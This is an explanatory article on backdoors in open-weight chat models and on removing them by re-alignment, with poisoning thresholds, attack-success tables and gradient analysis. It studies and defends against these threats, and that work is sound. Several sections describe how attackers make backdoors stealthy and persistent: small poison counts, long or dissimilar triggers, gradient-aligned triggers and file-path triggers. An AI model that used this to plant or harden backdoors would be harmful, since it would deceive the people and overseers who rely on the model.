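# Re-aligning open-weight chat models to remove backdoors: methods, results and limits

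## Backdoored chat models and what a downstream user can do about them

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. No one can tell from these large tables of numbers how the model will respond to every input, so whoever adopts it has to take its earlier training on trust. Someone with bad intentions who handled the model before release could have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a few words, a topic or a certain sequence of messages.

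One remedy for a downstream user, meaning someone who receives the finished model, is re-alignment. The user trains the model further on refusals of harmful requests, usually mixed with ordinary helpful answers, hoping to overwrite the planted behaviour. This removes some backdoors but not others, and the user usually has no direct way to tell whether it worked.

### Terms and measures

A chat model is trained in several rounds. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. All of these rounds adjust the same weights, so poisoned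 examples in an early round can still affect the finished model, and a later round might undo their effects.

Suppose a chat model has a harmless backdoor whose trigger is a nonsense word. When a user asks in English how long to boil an egg, the model answers in English. If the user adds the nonsense word to the end of the question, the model gives the same advice in German. A malicious backdoor works the same way, but the trigger might make the model fully answer a request for help with a robbery that it would otherwise refuse.

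Researchers evaluate such a model with three measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. For example, if the planted behaviour is answering in German and the model does so on 900 of 1,000 triggered questions, the ASR is 90%. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts without the trigger that the model declines. Utility is how well the model does ordinary tasks. It is usually measured with benchmarks such as MT-Bench, which grades answers in short conversations, or MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs all three to be high. Successful re-alignment lowers the ASR to that of a model that never had the backdoor, while keeping the refusal rate and utility high.

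Researchers count successes differently, so ASR figures from different papers should be compared with care. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt 32 tries and counted a success if any try produced the planted behaviour. If every try succeeded independently with probability p, the score would be 1 − (1 − p)^32, so a backdoor that fires on 5% of tries would score about 81%. They count this way because a deployed system encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

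### What the attacker and the user each have

An attacker in this setting can plant a backdoor in several ways before release. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, consider someone who plants documents on the public web, where developers collect pretraining text, and someone who gets examples into the fine-tuning data, for instance by infiltrating an outside contractor. They add that researchers have studied less well how practical it is to go through a contractor. An attacker can also retrain a finished model and upload the result. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, treat both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as supply-chain risks for coding assistants.

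Once the model is released, the attacker cannot control what the user trains it on or for how long, but can prepare for later training by choosing a backdoor that is hard to overwrite. The trigger also has to reach the model. The attacker may type it or leave it on a web page that the model will read, but a trigger can also appear without the attacker's involvement. Hu and colleagues used an ordinary-looking kind of file path, which the victim's own request supplies. In their largest model, its success rate was 92.7% by the 32-try count, compared with 10.5% for a rare string placed in the input. Keeping strangers away from the input is therefore not enough to make a user safe.

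Most people cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they adopt one from a third party, as *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) describes. The user has the weights and can gather or write some safe data, but does not have the trigger, the poisoned data, or a clean copy of the model for comparison.

These gaps rule out some removal methods. Targeted unlearning, which trains a model to ignore a trigger, requires knowing the trigger. Other methods transfer behaviour from a clean reference model, which the user doesn't have. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that existing removal methods typically require the trigger, a benign reference model, or a lot of computing power. Re-alignment is appealing mainly because it needs neither the trigger nor a reference model. A user can also try to recover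 the trigger from the weights, choose a model whose origins are better documented, or limit the damage that a triggered model could do. For models that run commands on a computer, Hu and colleagues favour limiting the damage by running the model in an isolated environment with few privileges and asking a human to confirm risky actions.

A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure the refusal rate and utility before and after re-alignment, but not the ASR, which requires triggered prompts. Researchers can measure it because they planted the backdoor themselves. Their experiments are therefore the main evidence on whether a procedure works, and the user has to judge how closely an unknown backdoor might resemble the ones the researchers tested.

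### Why passing a safety test proves little

An ordinary safety test feeds a model harmful prompts and counts the refusals. These prompts don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the test can miss the backdoor. Training can push the refusal rate close to zero when the trigger is added to a harmful prompt, while leaving the rate without the trigger unchanged.

Souly and colleagues backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on data that included poisoned examples. The model then complied with harmful requests when the trigger followed them and still refused when it was absent. It also mostly refused when a similar-looking string replaced the trigger. On standard benchmarks, it performed about as well as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

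Bayes' rule puts the point exactly. The odds that a model has a backdoor, after it passes a test, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(pass | backdoored) / P(pass | clean).

If backdoored and clean models pass equally often, the ratio is 1, and a pass doesn't change the probability that a model is backdoored. Adding more prompts of the same sort doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves on such prompts. The test still catches models that are openly unsafe, as many altered models are.

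Tests of ability don't reveal a backdoor either. Hu and colleagues compared poisoned and unpoisoned versions of a model with 4 billion parameters, and after pretraining the two averaged 58.5% and 58.3% on a set of common benchmarks. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. These tests have the same limits after re-alignment. A higher refusal rate shows that the model declines more untriggered requests, but the backdoor may be as strong as before.

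### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. That would have made large models harder to poison, because they train on so much text that even a small percentage is an enormous number of documents. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. An attack counted as successful if perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50.

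The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, with rises above 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The larger models were no harder to poison than the smaller ones, despite being trained on over twenty times more clean data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

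An attacker could plausibly place that much text. Earlier work found that at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens were open to tampering. Building on that work, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) estimates that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough in the 13-billion-parameter model.

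The figure of 250 may not hold for every backdoor, however. Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model. Hu and colleagues tried something harder. They poisoned only the pretraining data and tested whether the finished model would run a specific command after a full course of clean later training. With 2,500 documents and a rare-string trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 tries each, and on none without the trigger. The exact rate is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. Still, the backdoor was far weaker than the gibberish one, despite using ten times as many documents. The safest reading is that the amount of poison needed depends on the behaviour and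 on the training that follows, and that it can be very small.

### Models released with planted triggers

Two families of open-weight models contain triggers that their developers planted deliberately and disclosed, so that others could study backdoors under realistic conditions.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted two triggers, one that switches the output from English to French and one that switches it from English to German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, which the model saw once. On 1,000 held-out web texts, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest, and the German trigger worked 89.6% and 99.0% of the time. The result shows that a backdoor can take hold amid trillions of clean tokens, but not that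 250 documents would be enough at that scale, since the team used about a hundred times as many.

Anyone who wants to practise re-alignment on Gaperon should first measure the trigger's attack success rate (ASR). *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports inconsistent results with the German trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, attributes them to the small amount of German in the model's pretraining data, and limits its analysis to the French trigger.

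The Swiss model Apertus, which has versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, was trained on much less poisoned data. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers tried to teach the model to reply in German to an English question when a certain string is present, as in the boiled-egg example. They put 50 such conversations into the pretraining data, twice each, and none into later training, to see whether the behaviour would persist. The model therefore had 100 exposures, and in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor. The comparison is loose because the behaviours differ, but it is a reason not to assume that the trigger works.

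### Backdoors in circulation

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Reports of "malicious models" on public sites usually concern malicious code in a model's files, not a backdoor in the sense used here. Such code is ordinary malware and can run as soon as someone loads the model, whatever the prompt.

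Several reports describe model repositories that carry malicious code. According to heise online's report *Hugging Face*, the security firm ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face, a large public model-sharing site, that opened a reverse shell, which lets an outsider issue commands to the infected machine. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, described files that were named like ordinary weight files but searched the host computer and contacted outside servers when loaded. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* covers a fake OpenAI release, which the security firm HiddenLayer linked to six other repositories with nearly identical code. Re-alignment cannot prevent this harm, which occurs before any training starts, so malware scanning is the place to begin.

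As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a chat model released with a malicious backdoor in its weights, but there are many demonstrations. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted backdoors in five open-weight models that otherwise behaved normally. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft researchers had made a backdoor by altering a handful of neurons. The French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes a researcher who made one for under 100 dollars.

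AISLE, the security firm that published Mada's article, goes further, claiming in it that such tampering "has already happened in the wild", but this is unconfirmed. A solid case would need a named model, a trigger that others could reproduce, and some evidence that whoever planted it meant harm.

It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of confirmed cases is. A well-made backdoor does not show up in ordinary use or testing, so few would be found even if they were common. Attackers certainly have the opportunity to distribute them. In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had altered the weights to remove refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. All of them differ from their originals by design, so changed weights alone would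 not reveal a backdoor.

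## Running a re-alignment: data, number of passes and cost

To re-align a downloaded model, the user collects harmful prompts paired with refusals, mixes in ordinary helpful conversations, and trains the model on the mixture for several passes. The user then compares the model's safety and utility before and after training.

Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, ran this procedure on models they had backdoored themselves. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through an online service, and two sizes of Meta's Llama-2-chat. These models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

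### Collecting the data

For the safety half of the data, Cao and colleagues used only 20 refusals of requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. A user who doesn't know what the attacker planted has reason to cover more types of harm. That is why Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, took 50 examples from each of 19 categories of harm. The user should also keep some harmful prompts out of the training data to test the model on later.

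The other half consists of ordinary requests with helpful answers. For Llama-2, Cao and colleagues added 400 of these from OpenAssistant, a public collection of assistant conversations. Without them, a model can learn to refuse almost everything. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 refusals alone, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. When they added 12,000 general examples, the score was 63.4%.

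The general examples also weakened the safety training. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), the original model gave harmful answers 18.3% of the time. Training on refusals alone cut this to 0.05%, but training on the mixture cut it only to 15.3%. Mou and colleagues also tested ratios from one to five general examples per refusal. More general data preserved more of the model's ability but left it less safe, and no ratio avoided this trade-off.

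Cao and colleagues found that re-alignment was more effective against a backdoor in Llama-2-7B when they added 400 ordinary conversations to the 20 refusals. The improvement may come more from the extra training than from the helpful content, because 420 examples produce about twenty times as many weight updates per pass as 20 do. Their comparison doesn't separate the two effects. For GPT-3.5, they used only the 20 refusals. OpenAI had not disclosed how its service trained the model.

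### What the training does

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the answers in the training data more probable. It does this by lowering a number called the loss:

L(θ) = −E_(x,y)∼D [ log f_θ(y | x) ]

Here θ stands for the weights being trained and D for the training data. Each example in D is a pair (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the desired answer, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful reply otherwise. The term f_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ produces y in response to x, and E means the average over the examples. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes very negative as the probability approaches 0, so the minus sign makes the loss high when the desired answers are improbable.

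A model produces its answer one token at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

log f_θ(y | x) = Σ_i log f_θ(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

If a refusal starts with "Sorry" and the model gives that token a probability of 1%, the token adds −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, to the loss for that example. If training raises the probability to 99%, the token adds only about 0.01. At each step, the training software computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it.

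The user's data contain no triggered prompts, so the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to them. It can fall to nearly zero while the backdoor still works. If the backdoor weakens, that is a side effect of training on other prompts.

### Choosing the weights to train and the number of passes

Full training can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, the correction is a product BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%. QLoRA, a variant that Cao and colleagues used for Llama-2, saves memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each.

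A pass, or epoch, is one run through all the training data. Cao and colleagues defined three levels of re-alignment, which use the same data but more passes at each level. Level 2 is two passes over the 20 refusals for GPT-3.5 and five passes over the 420 examples for Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues used five passes in their re-alignment experiments, with a LoRA rank of 16 and, for supervised training, a learning rate of 0.0002. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. These settings are a reasonable starting point, although no one has shown that they are the best for removing a backdoor.

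### Measuring before and after

Before and after training, the user should measure the refusal rate on the harmful prompts kept out of training, the share of harmless requests that the model answers, and a utility score. Small test sets give rough results. Cao and colleagues tested their models on 300 AdvBench prompts and on 50 from a 2023 competition on detecting hidden behaviours (TDC). On the 50-prompt set, one answer changes the result by two percentage points. GPT-4 judged the answers and counted one as harmful only if it had real content, not just a promise to help.

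Re-alignment can lower the refusal rate, so it needs checking. Zhang and colleagues tried to strip the safety training from Gemma-2, an open-weight Google model, but most of their methods had little effect. When they then used LoRA to re-align the versions that were still safe, those versions gave harmful answers more often. A backdoored model is similar because it already refuses most harmful prompts that lack the trigger.

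### What re-alignment removed

Cao and colleagues first tested re-alignment on models without a backdoor, which they had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests with no trigger. Across the three models and two test sets, the models answered 80% to 100% of harmful prompts before re-alignment and 0% to 6% after level 1. Light re-alignment was therefore enough for these openly unsafe models.

They then planted backdoors triggered by either a few unrelated words or a short phrase. When the trigger was present, the model complied with harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the AdvBench prompts.

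| Model and trigger | Before | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, words | 94.7% | 42% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, phrase | 72.3% | 3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, words | 97.3% | 24% | 7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, phrase | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, words | 95% | 91.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase | 83.3% | 16.7% | 14.7% | 6.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, words | 96.7% | 60% | 41.7% | 40% |

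For the model in the first row, the refusal rate without the trigger was 96.7% before re-alignment, 99.7% after level 1 and 100% after level 2. The ASR fell to 42% after level 1 and 2% after level 2, but a user would see only the rise of about three points in the refusal rate.

The GPT-3.5 results are clearer evidence against stopping early. Level 1 took the openly unsafe version from 100% to 0% on the same prompts, but reduced the word-trigger backdoor only from 95% to 91.7%. The refusal rate without the trigger stayed at 100%. One more pass removed nearly all of the backdoor, so a user who chose the number of passes by testing on an openly unsafe model would have stopped too soon.

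More passes did not always remove the backdoor. Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama, still complied with 40% of triggered prompts after level 3, while refusing every prompt without the trigger. Most of its improvement came at level 1, and the last step changed little. Re-alignment can thus usually, but not always, remove short triggers, and much longer ones were far harder to remove in the same experiments.

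The remaining ASR should also be compared with how often the model fails to refuse without the trigger. On the 50 TDC prompts, Llama-2-7B with the phrase trigger had an ASR of 16% after level 3, but it also failed to refuse 16% of those prompts without the trigger, so the trigger no longer made a visible difference. For GPT-3.5 with the phrase trigger, the figures were 14% with the trigger and 0% without it. That gap points to a remaining backdoor, though it amounts to only seven prompts.

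### What it cost

Cao and colleagues measured utility with MT-Bench, whose scores run from 1 to 10. They report that level 3 reduced the three models' scores by 15%, 25% and 9% relative to the original models, which had no backdoor. Planting the backdoors caused part of that loss. The backdoored model is the better baseline for judging how much utility re-alignment removes, because a user who receives that model starts with the earlier loss.

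| Model | Original | Backdoored | After level 3 | Loss from original | Loss from backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.27 | 5.68 | 5.36 | 15% | 6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.65 | 6.05 | 4.98 | 25% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.43 | 7.98 | 7.69 | 9% | 4% |

For Llama-2-7B, for example, the loss is (5.68 − 5.36) / 5.68, or about 6%. At level 2, this model lost only about 2%. The 13-billion-parameter version lost much more, 9% at level 1 and 15% at level 2, and it is unclear why. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher after level 3 than after level 2, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths of a point are noise.

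The loss also depends on the test. At level 3, the backdoored Llama-2 models each lost just under three percentage points on MMLU, even the 13-billion-parameter one. That model seems to have kept most of its knowledge while getting worse at conversation, so a user who checks only a multiple-choice benchmark could miss the damage. All of these scores come from models with long triggers. Cao and colleagues did not report the loss for the short-trigger models in the earlier table, but it is probably similar, since the re-alignment was the same.

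### Supervised or preference training

Instead of imitating good answers, a model can learn from comparisons between better and worse ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with the loss

L(θ) = −log σ( β log [f_θ(y⁺ | x) / f_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [f_θ(y⁻ | x) / f_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

averaged over the examples. Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, such as a refusal, and y⁻ is the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The reference f_ref is a frozen copy of a model, usually the one that training starts from. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable, relative to the reference, and the rejected one less so. For a downstream user, the reference is normally the received model itself, backdoor included.

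Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes more work because the developer first has to train a separate reward model to score answers by people's preferences. The developer then trains the chat model to give answers that score higher, often with an algorithm called PPO.

Recent comparisons disagree about which method makes a model safest. Zhang and colleagues re-aligned openly unsafe versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that DPO generally restored the most safety but also reduced utility the most, except in models that an attacker had made unsafe with LoRA or QLoRA. Mou and colleagues found that supervised training on refusals worked better than DPO in ordinary chat models. With LoRA, it cut the jailbreak success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 40% to 8%, while DPO only cut it to 29%. Neither method changed the model's MT-Bench score much.

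Differences in the training data probably explain some of the disagreement. Mou and colleagues trained on consistently safe responses to jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues used preference datasets, in which the preferred answer is only safer than the rejected one and may not be a refusal. Training a model to imitate such preferred answers is a weak way to teach refusal, but with DPO the model can still learn from how they differ from the rejected ones.

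Neither team tested backdoored models. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) tested a backdoored version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on Chinese counselling conversations. The trigger made the model's next reply steer the user towards an intervention the attacker had chosen. The ASR was 84% before re-alignment, 85% after DPO on 10,000 safety examples, and 51% after PPO with a safety reward model.

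This is weak evidence against DPO in general. The safety data were in English and covered harmful content, while the planted behaviour was a subtle bias in Chinese advice. Xia and colleagues also did not try supervised training, which might have failed in the same way. But their result shows that training on a large safety dataset can leave a backdoor intact when the data don't cover the planted behaviour.

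### LoRA or full training

LoRA has generally preserved utility better than full training. When Mou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on refusals alone, LoRA lowered its MMLU score by one point, compared with 45 for full training, and made it almost as resistant to jailbreaks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar advantage in models trained to reason at length, where even a rank of 1 was enough. The advantage disappeared in a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. They suggest that LoRA works best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability it must preserve is complex.

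A method that changes little of a model might also leave its backdoor in place. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found this in sentiment classifiers. After LoRA training on clean data, a backdoor in BERT, an older and smaller language model, still had an ASR of 99.7%. In a LLaMA model, full training weakened the backdoor substantially, while LoRA had almost no effect. This doesn't always happen, since Cao and colleagues removed most of the short-trigger backdoors from Llama-2 with QLoRA. Classifying sentiment is also a much narrower task than holding a conversation, so the results may not carry over to chat models.

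As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have re-aligned the same backdoored chat model with supervised training, DPO and RLHF, or with LoRA and full training, and compared the ASR. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the attack of Cao and colleagues on newer small models, but tested specialised defences against it instead of ordinary re-alignment. Until someone runs the comparison, supervised training on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers is the sensible default, because it is cheap and has removed some backdoors from chat models. Full training is worth trying if the user has enough memory and can check utility carefully, but the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments on classifiers.

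## Why training without the trigger removes some backdoors and not others

Re-alignment data don't contain the trigger, but re-alignment still removed most of the short-trigger backdoors that Cao and colleagues planted, though not the one in Vicuna. Whether it removes a backdoor depends on how training on ordinary prompts changes the model's answers to triggered ones. A short calculation gives a first estimate.

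### What one training step does to a backdoor

Let L_r be the loss on the re-alignment data. Let L_b be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model gives the planted answers to triggered prompts. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Call the two gradients g_r and g_b. A re-alignment step of size η moves the weights θ against g_r:

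θ′ = θ − η g_r

For a small step, the change in L_b is roughly its gradient multiplied by the movement:

L_b(θ′) − L_b(θ) ≈ −η (g_b · g_r) = −η |g_b| |g_r| cos φ

Here φ is the angle between the gradients. The step size and the two gradient lengths are positive, so the sign of cos φ determines whether L_b rises or falls. Weakening the backdoor means raising L_b, which requires a negative cosine. The gradients then conflict, and a step that improves the model on the re-alignment data makes the planted answers less likely.

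Suppose a model has only two weights. Both gradients have length 1, g_b is (1, 0) and η is 0.1. L_b starts at 0.20, which means the planted answer has a probability of 82%.

| g_r | Cosine | Change in L_b | New L_b | Probability of planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | +0.06 | 0.26 | 77% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 82% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 87% |

L_r falls by about 0.1 in every row, so the user would see the same progress whether the backdoor weakened, stayed the same or grew stronger. Computing g_b would show which of these happened, but that requires prompts containing the trigger.

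The estimate leaves out curvature, which matters most for a well-planted backdoor. The attacker's training has already brought L_b close to a minimum, where g_b is nearly zero, so the estimated change is tiny whatever the cosine. From a minimum, however, the loss can only rise or stay level, so moving the weights far enough may weaken the backdoor even without a conflict. The distance needed depends on how steeply the loss curves upwards. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that backdoored models settle in sharper minima than benign ones. A small step therefore needs a negative cosine to weaken a backdoor, but a whole training run may remove one without it.

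Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies their formula to the first token of an answer:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

In this formula, x is a training prompt, y is the desired token, x′ is another prompt, such as one with a trigger, and π is the model's probabilities. G is the remaining error on the training prompt, and K measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs respond to changes in the weights. A converts changes in the model's raw outputs into changes in log-probability. Training on x therefore barely affects a triggered prompt if the model already answers x as desired, or if it processes the two prompts very differently.

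The formula describes a single training step, but K may stay stable enough for the argument to hold over more steps. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared K during fine-tuning with its initial value and found a cosine similarity above 0.99. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports that K was also fairly stable in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. If the same holds for backdoored models, prompts that barely affect each other at the start will mostly stay that way. But the similarity averaged over ordinary data could be high even if K changed a lot for prompts containing a rare trigger.

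### When the model already refuses

A model that already gives the refusals in the training data learns little from them. If it gives "Sorry" a probability of 1%, the error on that token is 0.99, but at 99% the error is only 0.01. In the two-weight example, making g_r a hundred times shorter cuts the change in L_b from 0.06 to 0.0006 at a cosine of −0.6, so the user would need about a hundred steps to produce the change that one step produced before.

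In practice, many training runs, including those of Cao and colleagues on Llama-2, use a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its recent size. The weights may therefore keep moving even when the gradients are small, but more of that movement comes from the quirks of individual examples.

Hao and colleagues tested a backdoor that fired only after two topics had come up in a conversation, and it largely survived re-alignment. Their attacker had mixed 10,000 refusals and 10,000 helpful conversations into the poisoned data. The user then re-aligned the model on 10,000 new examples of each kind from the same sources. They think the backdoor survived because the loss on these new examples was already low, so the gradients were small and training barely changed the weights.

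They reported neither the starting loss nor how far the weights moved, so they did not test this directly. They did vary the data for TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. The backdoor generally survived better when the attacker's share of ordinary data grew from 10,000 to 40,000 examples, and worse when the re-alignment data grew over the same range. Re-alignment data from a different source also weakened it slightly. The ASR stayed above 50% throughout. These results fit the explanation but could also have other causes, because more data means more training steps, and a new source can change the direction of the gradient as well as its size.

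For comparison, they planted a backdoor whose trigger was a single harmful topic, and re-alignment cut its ASR from 78% to 10%. The re-alignment data included refusals of questions on that topic, so it effectively paired triggered prompts with safe answers. The gradients would have been large and in direct conflict. The result confirms that re-alignment works well when the data happen to cover the trigger, but it can't separate the effects of the gradient's size and direction.

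A high refusal rate does not seem to protect a backdoor by itself. The backdoored GPT-3.5 of Cao and colleagues refused every untriggered AdvBench prompt before re-alignment, yet two passes removed nearly all of its word-trigger backdoor. One possible reason is that a model can refuse in different words from those in the training data, so the loss is well above zero even when the refusal rate is 100%. A user can check this by recording the loss before the first update. If it is very low, the run may change little.

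*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) is the closest thing to a direct test, though it studied classifiers. It reports that ordinary fine-tuning often left a model stuck in a "backdoor region", even with all the available clean data. Moving the weights further from their starting point lowered the ASR and preserved accuracy. This supports the claim that backdoors survive when the weights move little, but not the claim that a low starting loss keeps the movement small.

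*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean training removes any backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Clean training then ends at the same weights wherever it starts, and the number of steps needed depends on the proportion of poisoned data. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape. Many different sets of weights can fit the clean data equally well, some with the backdoor and some without, so minimizing the clean loss doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor.

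### When the model processes triggered prompts differently

Cao and colleagues explain survival by how much a triggered prompt resembles an ordinary one inside the model. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which takes the list of numbers h that represents a token and computes

a = f(hW₁ + b₁), then aW₂ + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights, and f is a fixed function. The intermediate list a holds the block's activations. Cao and colleagues recorded these activations at the last token of three inputs to a backdoored Llama-2-7B: a harmful question with the trigger, the same question without the trigger, and the trigger alone. They then measured the cosine similarity between the activations for the question with the trigger and those for each of the other two inputs.

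| Layer | Short phrase: similarity to question | Short phrase: similarity to trigger | Long sentence: similarity to question | Long sentence: similarity to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

At layer 20, a question with the short trigger phrase is much more similar to the bare question (0.94) than to the trigger (0.49). A question with the long trigger sentence is more similar to the trigger (0.84) than to the bare question (0.46). Long triggers also survived re-alignment much better than short ones. Cao and colleagues infer that training on bare questions also changes the model's response to short triggers but has less effect on long ones.

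The first-order argument gives this idea a more exact form. For one token, the gradient with respect to W₂ is the product of the activations a and a list δ, which gives how the loss changes with the block's output. For two prompts, the dot product of these gradients is

(a · a′)(δ · δ′)

Similar activations therefore increase one prompt's effect on the other, but whether that effect is helpful depends on δ · δ′. When one prompt's target is a refusal and the other's is a harmful answer, the two δ lists plausibly point in opposite directions, and high overlap then weakens the backdoor. Lowering the overlap from 0.94 to 0.46 would roughly halve the effect if nothing else changed. However, the formula covers only one token and one matrix, while the full gradient adds up contributions from all tokens and matrices.

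The measurements mostly fit this explanation. In Llama-2-7B, the short random words overlapped less with the question at layer 20 than the phrase did (0.87 against 0.94), and their backdoor survived light re-alignment better. In Vicuna, where the short trigger's backdoor was hard to remove, the overlap was even lower, at 0.73.

But these are correlations, and there is an exception. After the heaviest re-alignment of Llama-2-7B, a trigger of many random words worked more often on AdvBench than the long sentence did, even though it overlapped slightly more with the bare question. Length is also a confounder, because a longer trigger gives the model more tokens to recognise as well as changing its activations. An experiment would have to vary overlap while keeping trigger length fixed to show that overlap itself matters.

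### Measuring gradient similarity

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared gradients for two backdoors in a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Both backdoors started with an ASR of 100%. One had an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens, and its gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the clean task's gradient. After clean fine-tuning on the same task, its ASR fell to 70%. They chose the other trigger to make the backdoor's gradient more like the clean task's. The similarity was 0.60, and the ASR stayed at 100% after fine-tuning.

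The backdoor with the more similar gradients survived better, as expected. But both cosines are positive, so by the first-order argument, both backdoors should have grown stronger, or at least not weakened. Cui and colleagues describe the gradients with a cosine of 0.20 as conflicting, but under that argument, gradients conflict only when their cosine is negative.

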